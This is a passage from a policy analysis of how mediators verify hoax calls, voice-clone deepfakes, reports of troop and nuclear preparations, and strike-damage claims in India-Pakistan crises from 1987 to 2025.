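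In *Might Hoax Call Have Triggered A War?*, a Pakistani minister told Bokhari that the caller's number belonged to Mukherjee's office. India answered that no one had called from the ministry's numbers and that someone must have faked the caller ID. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee accused people in Pakistan of using the affair to distract from the origins of the Mumbai attack.

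A year later Pakistani investigators told Dawn that the caller was instead Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said Sheikh had a hidden mobile phone with a British SIM card. He first rang Mukherjee's office and claimed to be Zardari. Indian staff began checking and told him the minister would be in touch. Sheikh then rang Zardari and the army chief, General Ashfaq Kayani, posing as Mukherjee. He also tried to reach Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

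On this account, the Indian number in Pakistan's records was real, and it was there because the Indian ministry had rung Islamabad to check whether Zardari had called. If so, the Indian staff followed good procedure, and their check gave Pakistan what looked like proof of the threat. The account also fits the notes that Mukherjee's office had prepared for a call from Zardari, though nobody has shown that the two were connected.

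The explanation has gaps. India had told Washington that no call went out from the ministry's numbers, which would rule out a checking call. The army's spokesman found it unbelievable that the impostor had reached Kayani. The investigators said they had solved the case within hours and that intelligence agencies had raided the prison the next morning, yet Rehman was still blaming the Indian ministry eight days after the raid. Either nobody had told her or the government preferred the earlier story. But a senior prison official confirmed that searchers had found phones and SIM cards on Sheikh, and Yusuf and Zeb also attribute the call to a jailed militant.

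### Why the hoax failed

If the investigators were right, the same man called offices in New Delhi, Washington and Islamabad that night, and only the staff in Islamabad put him through. The hoax was exposed because Rice could reach Mukherjee, whose name the caller had used. She had already spoken to Mukherjee by telephone twice since the attack began, so she could compare the threat with what he had told her. Zardari had met Mukherjee in May but, if Kumar's corrected account is right, had never heard his voice on the telephone.

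Mukherjee's denial could not prove that no Indian official had made the call, and American diplomats in New Delhi kept asking whether someone else in the government had. But an ultimatum carries weight only while a government backs it, and India's foreign minister had now disowned this one to the US secretary of state. A government planning a surprise attack might have issued the same denial, so Washington still needed to watch Indian forces.

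The check took time that Washington needed for other things. A former official told Nayak and Krepon that the episode showed how a side event can take up so much attention that nobody gets to the real issues.

There may also have been a real threat that evening. Rice recalled that Mukherjee admitted telling Qureshi that Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war" but said Qureshi had misunderstood him. Kumar told the embassy that Mukherjee had only read out agreed talking points, and Qureshi said publicly that nobody had threatened him. If Rice remembered correctly, the impostor was exaggerating something the real minister had just said, which would have made the hoax easier to believe.

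### What a voice clone changes

Impostors were reaching national leaders long before they had AI. Walker (2022), in *Playing Telephone*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists successful hoax calls from 2003 onwards. In 2020 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, spoke for ten minutes with a Russian prankster he believed was the UN secretary-general. In 2022 someone posing as an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a request to a British government department, which forwarded it to the defence ministry, and the defence secretary then spoke to an impostor posing as Ukraine's prime minister. Walker mostly blames procedure. Officials forward requests without checking them, and leaders overestimate how well they know one another, so they miss a slightly wrong voice or turn of phrase.

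A voice clone would therefore have added little to the call to Zardari. It would have mattered far more in a call to Rice or Qureshi, who had both just spoken to Mukherjee. Cloning also makes impersonation easier, because an impostor no longer needs a talent for mimicry and can copy the voice of most foreign ministers from hours of public recordings.

The impostor of 2008 had to make his calls one after another. With cloned voices, a small group could call a president, an army chief and the American embassy within the same few minutes. Each recipient would then learn that the others had heard the same threat, and might mistake a single source for three independent ones.

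An impostor could also fake the confirmation. In Rice's account, her decisive conversation with Mukherjee was an incoming call, which she was expecting because she had been trying to reach him. Staff are least likely to question a call they are waiting for, and someone who knew she was waiting could have called first, imitating Mukherjee's voice, and told her the threat was real.

An impostor with a perfect voice clone still does not control the real minister's telephone, so the quality of the imitation makes no difference when staff place the call themselves to a number they already trust. The number displayed on an incoming call was already unreliable in 2008. A good voice also does not make a message fit with everything else the listener knows. Rice had doubted the threat before she spoke to anyone claiming to have made it.

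### Forging the mediator's voice

India and Pakistan also have to judge whether messages from Washington are genuine. Each adjusts its behaviour to what US mediators say about blame and restraint, so a forger has good reason to impersonate them.

In May 2025, after the ceasefire, a video circulated in which President Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the truce with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians and to warn of nuclear war. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced the footage to a White House news conference in September 2020. Dominic Lees, a generative AI expert at the University of Reading, told the British fact-checking organisation that the forger had probably trained a voice-cloning tool on samples of Trump's speech, typed in the new words and used another tool to match the lips to them. The speech had an odd rhythm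 and the mouth was blurred, but one copy on Facebook had more than 344,000 views.

Either government could have checked the video with one call to its embassy in Washington, and there is no sign that either acted on it. The public could not check it that way, and the claim was plausible because India and Pakistan were accusing each other of ceasefire violations. Trump had announced the ceasefire himself, so a public verdict from him would not have seemed strange.

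The second case involved private messages. In mid-June 2025, about five weeks after the ceasefire, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. A State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* lists at least five people the impostor contacted, including three foreign ministers, and describes voicemails left for at least two of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the department had warned all embassies and consulates. Officials did not name the ministers, so it is not known whether South Asia was involved. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, officials suspected that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts.

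The account's display name looked like Rubio's official email address, but that address didn't work, and Signal users choose their own display names. The name was falsely reassuring, as was the Indian number that appeared on Pakistan's telephone in 2008. Voicemail also helps a forger because the recipient can't ask questions. An impostor could leave a voicemail telling Islamabad that India had agreed to hold back, or New Delhi that Washington would not object to a strike.

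American practice in 2008 would have made a forged message easier to detect. Officials divided up the calls so that each dealt with a counterpart they already knew. Ambassadors joined the most senior officials in Washington by secure video and took their instructions directly. A Pakistani official who doubted a message could therefore have asked the American ambassador in Islamabad, who would have known what Washington had decided. This protection weakens as mediators rely more on personal phones and improvised calls.

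### Senator McCain's warning

A message can mislead even when it really comes from the person named. In early December 2008 Senator John McCain, who had just lost the presidential election, flew from New Delhi to Pakistan with two other senators. On 6 December he told Nawaz Sharif, by then an opposition leader, that without concrete steps from Pakistan "you will see concrete action from India", according to U.S. Consulate Lahore's *Nawaz Sharif Tells Codel Mccain Pakistanis Were Involved In Mumbai* (2008). He was more specific with a group of Pakistani journalists, telling them that Indian air strikes could be a "matter of days" away, according to The Daily Star's *McCain warns Pakistan of Indian strikes* (2008).

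The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a third version from Khurshid Mahmood Kasuri, a former foreign minister. He later recalled McCain asking him how Pakistan would react to a limited strike on Muridke, the town near Lahore where Lashkar had its headquarters.

Pakistani listeners could have heard this as McCain's personal opinion, as a threat India wanted him to deliver, or as a hint that Washington would not stand in India's way. Yusuf and Zeb write that American leaders had authorised the trip but that it was unclear at the time whether they had approved this message. India had in fact told Washington that it was not planning military action. Pakistan responded by asking Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, to tell India that it would retaliate immediately against any strike.

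One American diplomat told Nayak and Krepon that McCain had "over-dramatized the degree of Indian upset, which was useful", because he got Pakistan's attention. Pakistan raided a Lashkar camp that same weekend, but Rice and Mullen had already been pressing for action, so it is unclear how much McCain's warning contributed. The warning did provoke a threat to retaliate against an attack that India had no plan to make. Confirming McCain's identity would not have prevented any of this. His listeners needed to ask the American embassy whether he was speaking for the administration and whether India had asked him to pass anything on.

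### A procedure for suspect calls

Five steps, taken in order, would have quickly exposed the 2008 call. They work on ordinary telephones as well as permanent secure lines, and a mediator's staff and the offices of both rivals could all use them.

1. **End the call.** Staff note the time, the displayed number and the message, say that the office returns all such calls, and hang up. This fails when they are afraid of offending a minister or missing a deadline, and Zardari's staff skipped their checks precisely because the situation was tense. It is easier if the governments have agreed beforehand that everyone will do it.

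2. **Ring back on a number already held.** The number must come from the office's own records. By Dawn's description, Pakistan's routine was to ring the number the caller had given, which an impostor could have answered himself. The step also fails if the records are out of date, if someone has hijacked the line, or if the minister is travelling. Silence proves nothing, though it briefly frightened Rice. If the minister returns the call, staff should treat it as a new, unconfirmed call and ring out again.

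3. **Ask a second official.** Staff should reach this person on a different line and ask how he or she knows. Kumar was a genuine official speaking in good faith, and she was wrong. An official can also deny something honestly because colleagues have kept it secret, as Pakistani diplomats probably did over Kargil. The best person to ask is someone whose approval a real threat would have needed.

4. **Use an agreed challenge phrase.** The two offices settle on a question and answer in advance, preferably in person, and change them after each use. The phrase fails if it leaks, or if the minister forgets it in a crisis, so a wrong answer means only that the call is still unconfirmed. It also says nothing about whether the speaker has authority to make the threat. India and Pakistan may not trust each other enough to agree on one, but each could have one with Washington. Walker also suggests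 voice-recognition software, but that has to tell a real voice from a copy made to match it, and a phrase does not.

5. **Log the result before any alert changes.** The entry records who confirmed or denied the message, on which line and when, and it goes to the officers who control the forces and to the mediator. The step fails if commanders will not wait. One senior Pakistani official defended the armed patrols of 2008 on the ground that it was impossible to take chances, and if the threat had been real, a long delay would have helped India. Commanders could put up a few patrols on an unconfirmed threat if the log gives that as the reason and names who will call them off. They have less excuse for briefing reporters while the checks are still going on, as Pakistani officials did. A log that stays secret is also of limited use. According to Dawn, Pakistan marked its findings on the caller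 secret, so the Indian number went unexplained in public for a year.

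## Checking reports of troop, missile and nuclear preparations

A genuine warning can still be mistaken, because the official who gives it may sincerely believe a faulty intelligence report. When an Indian official tells Washington that Pakistan is about to attack, the mediator therefore has to check what Pakistan's forces are doing, sometimes within hours. American officials have made such checks since the first of these crises.

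### The misplaced division, 1986–87

From November 1986 to March 1987 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks in the Rajasthan desert. Sixteen divisions took part, three of them armoured. Pakistani analysts saw it as a threat, and Pakistan's army began manoeuvres near the Indian state of Punjab. Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India office, and Robert Oakley, who handled South Asia at the National Security Council, later described the American response in interviews published by ADST, which records American diplomats' recollections.

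A Pakistani armoured division either left its garrison or failed to return on time. Indian intelligence lost track of it and wrongly placed it at a threatening point near the border, when it was further back, covering several routes an invader might take. India was therefore reacting to a danger that did not exist, while Pakistan was reacting to the Indian exercise. Smith said the build-up began to remind American officials of 1914.

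American satellites showed that the division was not where India thought it was. The American ambassador told New Delhi this, but did not say where the division was or hand over any pictures. Oakley described the same practice with both governments. When either government's intelligence services produced an alarming report, American agencies checked it and usually found the situation much less dire. Washington then told that government its report was wrong, without describing the real situation.

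The method has four steps:

1. Observe the forces independently.
2. Compare the result with the report.
3. If the report is false, deny it without revealing sources.
4. Do the same for the other side.

Smith did not explain why Washington withheld the division's position, but there are two likely reasons. A photograph would have shown how much American satellites could see. An Indian commander would also have needed the position to attack the division, so if Washington had shared it, Pakistan could reasonably have treated the United States as working for Indian intelligence. A bare denial removed the cause of India's alarm without revealing the position or what the satellites could see.

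Even a denial without details reveals that a unit is not at the reported location. A government could invent reports about several places and learn from the denials where the unit is not. If Washington always denies false reports, other governments may take its silence as confirmation. A mediator can reduce both problems by sometimes declining to comment.

Smith recalled that participants at a later conference said the American information had helped defuse the crisis. Oakley gave much of the credit to President Zia ul-Haq and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, who agreed to watch a cricket match together. It also helped that a Pakistani military delegation negotiated the pull-back directly with India. Smith admitted that his office had been too confident in New Delhi. Satellites could locate tanks but could not show how India was making its decisions, and his office learned only later that Gandhi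 had been working through a small circle of advisers without fully consulting the rest of his government.

### The embassy line of 1990

By early 1990 an uprising had begun in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan denounced India's annual winter exercises as cover for an invasion and moved some forces towards the border. According to Feinstein's *Avoiding Another Close Call in South Asia*, India claimed that Pakistan would use militant attacks to support a wider military intervention.

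Oakley was now ambassador in Islamabad, and William Clark was his counterpart in New Delhi. They set up a line between their embassies. When Clark heard a rumour about Pakistan, he could ask Oakley to check it, and Oakley could ask Clark to check rumours about India. Each then told his host government what the other had found. Clark believed that both governments began to rely on these reports.

The Indian army chief, General Sharma, showed Clark's staff his maps and later let the American defence attaché verify the positions on the ground. Oakley made similar arrangements in Pakistan. A host that chooses what to show can hide things, but it would have been hard to mislead the attachés about each country's heavily armoured strike forces. The other country knew their locations well, and Clark reasoned that no sensible war plan would leave them behind. Neither country's strike forces had moved.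 Checking a few large formations that an attacker would need is easier than accounting for every unit.

The two ambassadors concluded that neither army was preparing for war, though they feared that politicians' speeches might push the armies into one. Washington was more alarmed, and in May it sent Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, first to Islamabad and then to New Delhi. Oakley briefed Clark on the Islamabad talks by secure telephone before Gates landed in India. India announced that it was withdrawing some units, and the crisis passed within about two weeks. Clark thought the visit allowed both governments to back down without losing face.

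During the mission, Gates also told Indian officials that Pakistan had agreed to close 31 training camps for militants, a claim that nobody could check in the same way. Pakistan later denied making this commitment.

### How nuclear the 1990 crisis was

In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker that the 1990 crisis had been the most dangerous nuclear confrontation since the Second World War. The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* quotes his central claim that American intelligence had concluded Pakistan had between six and ten weapons. Hersh added that a number of senior analysts were convinced some of these were already on F-16 aircraft. According to *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*, an article in International Security, he also wrote that Pakistan had openly deployed its main armoured units along the border. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 India-Pakistan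 Nuclear Showdown Detailed in Magazine* reports that Gates confirmed he had made the trip.

Clark's account contradicts the claim about the tanks. Later scholars found little to support the claim about the aircraft either, and traced much of Hersh's version to one anonymous American analyst. Several senior American, Indian and Pakistani officials have flatly denied Hersh's version. C. Uday Bhaskar, the retired Indian naval officer who wrote the Diplomat article, notes that Indian leaders gave Gates the impression that they had seen no such threat, so if Pakistan did consider using a nuclear weapon, only Washington had noticed.

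The administration had a reason to deny that there was an alert in the spring of 1990. American aid to Pakistan depended on the president certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon, and the administration stopped certifying this only that autumn. Bhaskar considers the question unresolved, and Feinstein cites senior officials from the same administration who described the crisis as close to nuclear war. But a single anonymous source is weak support for the claim that aircraft were armed, and the strike forces that any war would have needed had not moved. There is better evidence that fear of nuclear use made Washington act sooner, and some scholars think that each side's knowledge of the other's capability discouraged war without any alert. Gates's visit could have been useful even if the report that prompted it was wrong.

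### Nuclear preparations at Kargil, 1999

During the Kargil war, the nuclear alarm came from American intelligence. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, writes in *Back from nuclear brink* (2004) that just before Nawaz Sharif arrived in Washington for the meeting of 4 July 1999, officials learned that Pakistan "might be preparing its nuclear forces for deployment". More reports arrived overnight.

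Bruce Riedel, the White House adviser who sat in on the meeting with Sharif, has described the intelligence with less hedging. NDTV's *Pakistan was preparing to deploy nuclear weapons against India during Kargil war* quotes him as saying that the CIA's briefing that morning described Pakistan's preparations to deploy and possibly use nuclear weapons, and that the intelligence was "very compelling". The United States has published neither this intelligence nor the "alarming intelligence" that officials cited in May 2025.

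Washington had reassured the worried side in 1987, but in 1999 President Clinton confronted the suspected side, asking Sharif whether he knew how far his military had gone in preparing nuclear-armed missiles. Talbott writes that Sharif was genuinely surprised and later denied having ordered any such preparations. His denial is weak evidence that none took place, because the army had already concealed much of the Kargil operation from him.

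General Musharraf, who did control the army, later called talk of preparing nuclear strikes "preposterous" because Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. Neil Joeck, a former White House official, finds this hard to reconcile with a 31 May warning from Pakistan's foreign secretary that the country would not hesitate to use "any weapon" it had (*The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation*, 2008). He also asks how India was supposed to know that the weapons were not ready.

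India's army chief, General V. P. Malik, had one or two reports that Pakistani soldiers were clearing missile launch sites at the Tilla ranges, but no specific information that Pakistan was readying nuclear weapons. India still dispersed some of its own missiles as a precaution. Pakistan could have mistaken this for preparation to attack, and any Pakistani activity that American agencies saw in July might also have been a precaution.

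Riedel and Talbott both took part in a summit that their government considers a success, which gives them some reason to stress the danger. Musharraf had a stronger reason to deny it. The clearing of the launch sites makes it likely that something unusual was happening around Pakistan's missiles, but it is much less certain that nuclear warheads were involved.

Confirming an alarm also changes what a mediator can safely tell the other side. If Washington had passed its July reports to New Delhi, India might have dispersed more missiles or considered striking first. Correcting both sides' reports works best when the reports are false.

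### Intentions and promises, 2001–02

In the stand-off of 2001–02, India's mobilisation was visible to everyone, but Pakistan needed to know whether India would attack. Yusuf and Zeb write that the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, assured Pakistan that India would not, and said so publicly as early as 23 December 2001.

Satellite images of troop positions could hardly have settled whether India meant to attack Pakistan in January 2002, because an army that is bluffing can occupy the same positions as one that is about to attack. Even senior Indian officials later disagreed about their government's intentions. Stolar, a researcher at the Stimson Center, compares interviews that two of them gave in 2006. Brajesh Mishra, national security adviser during the crisis, said that the government had unanimously decided to cross the Line of Control and the border, but postponed the attack after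 the Americans urged it to wait for a speech by Musharraf. Jaswant Singh, foreign minister at the time, said there had been no risk of war at all. Joeck reports that Pakistan's leaders saw the mobilisation as a substitute for action, aimed mainly at Washington and London.

Alarm rose again after militants attacked the camp at Kaluchak in May 2002. There were unconfirmed reports of missile movements and unusual activity around Pakistan's nuclear sites, and Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. On 30 May the American ambassador in New Delhi ordered non-essential staff to leave India. Indian officials were furious, and privately accused Washington of giving in to terrorism. American officials also disagreed among themselves about the danger, depending on whether they worked in Washington, New Delhi or Islamabad, according to interviews by Nayak and Krepon reported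 by Rediff, an Indian news site.

In June, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage flew to Islamabad and then to New Delhi, where he announced that Musharraf had agreed to end infiltration across the Line of Control "permanently". Musharraf also pledged to dismantle militant training camps. Feinstein writes that India responded once it was satisfied that Musharraf had ordered a stop to infiltration and that the order was being carried out.

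An outsider could have verified only some of this. An intercept or an informant might reveal the order. Satellite images can show that people have left a camp, but not whether they have stopped fighting or moved elsewhere. Indian soldiers knew how many infiltrators they caught or killed, but a fall in that number could mean either that fewer men were crossing or that more were getting through. Nobody could verify the word "permanently", because it was a forecast.

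India's response suited this kind of promise because its first steps were reversible. It let commercial flights resume, chose a new high commissioner for Islamabad and pulled back some naval forces, but did not move its troops back until October. Perkovich (2002), writing for the Carnegie Endowment that May, had warned that Pakistan tended to abandon its promises once the pressure eased. The Arms Control Association's *Banking on an Outsider* later concluded that Pakistan had taken some steps but made no irreversible progress against the groups that attacked India.

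Armitage's announcement also put American credibility behind Musharraf's word. A mediator can rely on its own observation when it reports that a division is not at the border, but a leader whose promise it announces can still break that promise, as Gates had found with the 31 camps.

### The missile threat of February 2019

On 27 February 2019, the day after India bombed Balakot, Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot. Reuters reconstructed what followed from Western diplomats and government sources in three capitals. That evening India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, told the head of ISI, Asim Munir, over a secure line that India was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat said India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three missiles for every one India fired.

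Accounts of this threat differ. An Indian official told Reuters that the government was not aware of any such threat. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, later said that Pakistan had credible information about nine missiles. Yusuf and Zeb report one account in which the US national security adviser, John Bolton, warned Islamabad that India would strike unless it released the pilot. In another account they report, Pakistan learned of the plan from its own intelligence and alerted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Prime Minister Khan told parliament on 28 February that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before, and announced that Pakistan would return the pilot. These accounts make some kind of Indian threat very likely, though its size and how it reached Pakistan remain uncertain.

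Reuters's sources did not suggest that the missiles were nuclear-armed, but Pompeo, then secretary of state, remembers a nuclear crisis. Biswas's *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war* quotes his memoir. Pompeo was in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea when his staff woke him to speak to an Indian "counterpart", who believed that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike and said that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing while Washington sorted things out. He then reached Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, who said the report was untrue and that he believed India was preparing nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that it took a few hours, and good work by the American teams in both capitals, to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

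Pompeo calls his Indian counterpart "he", but India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj, as Lokmat Times (2023) noted. He may have meant Doval, whom the State Department listed among the people Pompeo spoke to. Pompeo concedes that he does not know precisely how close the two countries came to nuclear war. The passages Biswas quotes do not describe the evidence the American teams used.

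Yusuf and Zeb agree that the United States persuaded both sides that neither was considering nuclear deployment. But they write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat of India fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles, which conflicts with what Bajwa reportedly told Pompeo. Bajwa may have exaggerated his fear to get Washington to restrain India, or Pakistani officials may have played it down afterwards.

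Observers can also misread real evidence. Some of these missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a launcher may look the same from above with either one. On 27 February, Pakistan had convened its National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the military's spokesman publicly hinted at what that meant. Even if this signal was meant to worry Washington, it could easily have worried New Delhi too.

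Yusuf and Zeb write that India and Pakistan would each have to take several preparatory steps before a threat to use nuclear weapons became credible. This requirement helps a mediator because American agencies can watch for such steps, for example by looking for unusual activity at storage sites, even when they cannot see what is inside a missile. Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any crisis since 2001.

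### What the method depends on

The rivals have to believe the mediator's denials without seeing its evidence, but they need not think it neutral. Yusuf argues that India and Pakistan each used the United States because it had influence over the other, though neither trusted it to be impartial. A government can think that Washington favours its enemy and still believe what Washington tells it about a tank division, if earlier statements of this kind proved accurate.

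That trust has limits. In the days before the Balakot strike, Pakistan's foreign minister could not reach Pompeo, and after the strike American officials urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan retaliated without telling Washington. Islamabad will give less weight to American reassurances if it suspects they are meant to hold it back while India acts. A mediator that badly wants calm also has a motive to reassure when it isn't sure, and both rivals know this. Its denials are more credible if it sometimes says that it cannot tell.

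American sensors can also miss preparations. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence, and senior State Department officials learned of them from a public announcement. Expectations can also cause false alarms. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the idea of South Asia as the world's most likely "nuclear flashpoint" a decades-old cliché among Western officials and commentators. An analyst who believes it may mistake the clearing of an ordinary launch site for nuclear preparations.

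Few governments could replace the United States in checking these reports. Most of those that carried messages in 2025 have far fewer satellites and much less signals intelligence. China is strong in both, but India would have little reason to trust its word about Pakistan's forces.

### Forged images, launch videos and orders

The 2008 hoax call was fake, but no one has shown that the mistaken reports of troop movements and nuclear preparations in 1987, 1990 or 2019 were fabricated. Missing or misread information could account for them. A forger could try to cause the same alarms with a satellite image of tanks near the border, a video of a missile launch or a recording of an officer giving an order to prepare.

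If someone circulated a fake satellite image of a Pakistani armoured division near the Indian border, American analysts could look at the same place with their own satellites, without having to decide whether the image was authentic. The forger could not produce the hundreds of tanks, the fuel trucks and the radio traffic of a real division. Washington could then tell India that the division was not there, much as it did in 1987.

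Analysts can check a launch video in a similar way, because American early-warning satellites detect the heat of ballistic missile launches. Drones and low-flying cruise missiles, which both sides used heavily in 2025, give off much less heat, so the check is weaker for them. A real launch can also make a false caption seem true. If someone had presented footage of Pakistan's missile tests in May 2002 as the start of an attack, the satellites would have confirmed the launches, and analysts would have needed the missiles' paths to show that they were tests.

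Forged orders are harder to check, because an order produces nothing to photograph until somebody acts on it. In the first hour, one would expect to see no movement whether the order is real or fake. After several hours, a lack of movement is better evidence that there was no order, or that nobody is carrying it out.

Intelligence services that collect independently can also record the same deception. During the Kargil war, Pakistani officers discussed broadcasting staged messages in Pashto for Indian listeners to overhear. Someone could use a voice clone to transmit a false order in a known general's voice on a real military frequency. Indian and American listening posts might both record it, but matching recordings would show only that the transmission took place. To judge whether the order was real, analysts would need to locate the transmitter or find out whether any unit had responded.

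The method is weakest where the mediator cannot see the ground. Cloud, which is common during the summer monsoon, blocks ordinary satellite cameras. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, but their images are harder to interpret. Most imaging satellites also pass over a given place only at intervals. These intervals matter little for an armoured division, which takes days to move, but a truck-mounted missile launcher can leave a shelter and disappear under trees between two passes. Washington could tell India in 1987 that the division was not at a particular place, but it could rarely be as confident that no launcher had moved anywhere. A forger can exploit this by faking evidence of a mobile launcher on a cloudy night. Attachés cannot solve the problem, because they need the host's permission and time to travel.

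A forger can also bypass the mediator by giving the file to one rival's intelligence service, perhaps through an agent who believes it is real. The mediator then hears only a worried official's conclusion, as Pompeo did in 2019, and that official may refuse to describe the source. If the service also shares the report with American agencies, they may count it as separate confirmation of the claim.

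A forged report of military preparations can cause the preparations it describes. If a false report that Pakistan is readying its missiles leads India to disperse its own, American satellites will see a real dispersal. Pakistan may see it too and move its launchers, and a mediator who checks at that point will find that Pakistan is indeed preparing. The images will be accurate, and the only clue to the forgery will be the order of events. Agencies therefore need to keep dated observations of both sides' forces from before the first alarm.

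The mediator can still test the claim without seeing the file. It can ask the alarmed government which unit was seen, where and when. India or Pakistan could often answer without exposing an agent, just as Washington corrected India in 1987 without handing over its pictures. The mediator also has to ask for time to check, as Pompeo did. In 1999 India moved its missiles on the basis of one or two reports, and a government that acts that quickly may move its forces before Washington has looked into the claim.

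## Settling claims about strikes and losses

After strikes, India and Pakistan each publish their own account of what they destroyed and what they lost. A mediator has to follow these claims because they affect whether either government is politically able to stop fighting. A prime minister will find a ceasefire hard to accept if voters think the enemy is ahead, but voters who think their own side is winning may ask why he stopped.

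In May 2025, Indian television channels and social media spent four days reporting victories that never took place. *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Nabiya Khan, 2025) recounts that when the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, users abused him and his daughter until he locked his account on X.

Leaders also have to decide before anyone has measured the damage. Christopher Clary's reconstruction for the Stimson Center suggests that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, secured Pakistan's agreement to pursue a ceasefire on the morning of 10 May. Pakistan had fired its largest salvo hours earlier and probably knew little about what it had hit. Clary thinks its army may have felt that launching the salvo was enough to restore deterrence. Rubio needed to know that morning what each side believed, rightly or wrongly, it had achieved.

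### The raids Pakistan denied, 2016

On 29 September 2016, eleven days after the attack on the army camp at Uri, India announced it had struck targets across the Line of Control. Its director general of military operations said the army was ready for any response. He also asked Pakistan's army to cooperate against terrorism, a sign that India planned no further action. Pakistan said no such strike had taken place and took foreign diplomats to the alleged site.

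The tour could not settle the matter, because a small raid on foot may leave only spent cartridges and a burned hut, which the host can clear away before visitors arrive. Yusuf and Zeb describe a widespread view that the raids, if they happened, were much like the small incursions both armies routinely make across the line. India's decision to publicise them was new.

Each government could live with its own version of events. Modi, whom critics had accused of doing nothing after an attack on the Pathankot air base that January, could tell voters that he had avenged Uri. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so its leaders faced less pressure to hit back. India had not warned Washington beforehand, but afterwards it told American officials that it did not want further escalation, and they passed this on to Pakistan. If they had also produced proof of the raid, Pakistan would have lost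 its reason for not retaliating.

Yusuf and Zeb think the denial did harm later. Pakistan's inaction may have persuaded Indian officials that they could use limited force without retaliation, and Modi's triumphant publicity made it harder for him to do less after the next attack. India's 2019 air strike fits their argument.

### Balakot and the F-16, 2019

Indian aircraft bombed Balakot in the middle of the night, and Pakistan's leaders decided to wait for daylight to see what the bombs had hit. India said it had destroyed several multistorey buildings at a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp and killed more than 350 militants. Other accounts put India's claim at 300.

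Reuters compared satellite images of the camp and found it virtually unchanged since April 2018, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, an article on Indian fact-checkers. About a month after the strike, higher-resolution images weakened the claim further, The Wire reported. The Indian government then said the strike had been meant to show resolve. Much later, its foreign minister acknowledged that the strike had killed no Pakistani citizens.

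Satellite images can show where a bomb fell but not where the pilot meant it to fall. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistan's air force locked on to Indian military targets the next day and deliberately dropped its weapons about 500 yards away to show that it could have hit them. An outsider can confirm that the targets were not damaged, but has to take Pakistan's word that the misses were deliberate.

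India said that the pilot Pakistan captured in that day's air battle, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, had first shot down a Pakistani F-16, an American-built fighter more modern than his MiG-21. It offered three kinds of evidence:

- **Radio signatures and communications.** The Indian air force said these identified one of the lost aircraft as an F-16. Outsiders would have needed the recordings to judge.
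- **Two ejections.** Two sightings of pilots ejecting would suggest that two aircraft went down, but not whose they were.
- **Pieces of a missile.** India displayed fragments that it said an F-16 had fired, as Radhakrishna reported for Eastern Eye. These could show that an F-16 had taken part in the battle, but not what happened to it afterwards.

The United States had sold Pakistan its F-16s and could count them. On 4 April 2019 *Foreign Policy* quoted two unnamed American defence officials who said US personnel had counted the jets and found none missing. Pakistan had invited the count, which took several weeks because the conflict made some jets unavailable at first, according to The Express Tribune's *US debunks Indian claims of shooting down PAF F-16* (2019). A Bloomberg report carried by *Time* noted that Pakistan had consistently denied losing an F-16. The Indian air force stood by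 its claim to have shot one down.

A complete count is better evidence than wreckage or radio traffic because it covers every aircraft that could have been the missing one. But the public has only the word of two anonymous officials, without an accompanying inspection record. Still, Pakistan would have taken a large risk by inviting the seller to count a fleet that was one aircraft short.

### Aircraft and air bases, 2025

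In the Stimson Center paper, finished less than three weeks after the ceasefire, Clary sorted claims into those supported by physical evidence, those that were only plausible, and those that looked invented. He found that Pakistan's government had made many claims it could not substantiate. India's government had been more restrained, though it refused to say whether it had lost aircraft.

| Claim | Evidence Clary found | His judgement |
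|---|---|---|
| Pakistan shot down six Indian jets on 7 May | Images of three crash sites, video of an alleged fourth, foreign officials' confirmation of one or two losses | Up to four have some support |
| India shot down Pakistani aircraft | No supporting evidence from India | Plausible but unsupported |
| India hit 11 military sites on 9–10 May | Indian images of nine, commercial images of most of the air bases | Largely true |
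| Pakistan did major damage at 15 Indian air bases | India admitted limited damage at four places | Little damage likely |
| Pakistan destroyed part of an S-400 air defence system | No image of a disabled component | Possible, with almost no support |
| India hit nuclear storage at Kirana Hills | False radiation reports and video of unknown origin | Minimal evidence |
| Six Indian missiles landed in India's own Punjab | None | Apparently fictitious |

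The best evidence of India's losses came from the crash sites. Washington Post journalists located three, two in Indian-administered Kashmir and one in the Indian state of Punjab. They identified two of the wrecks as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan does not fly. Clary found no sign that either air force had sent manned aircraft across the border, so any wreck in India was presumably Indian.

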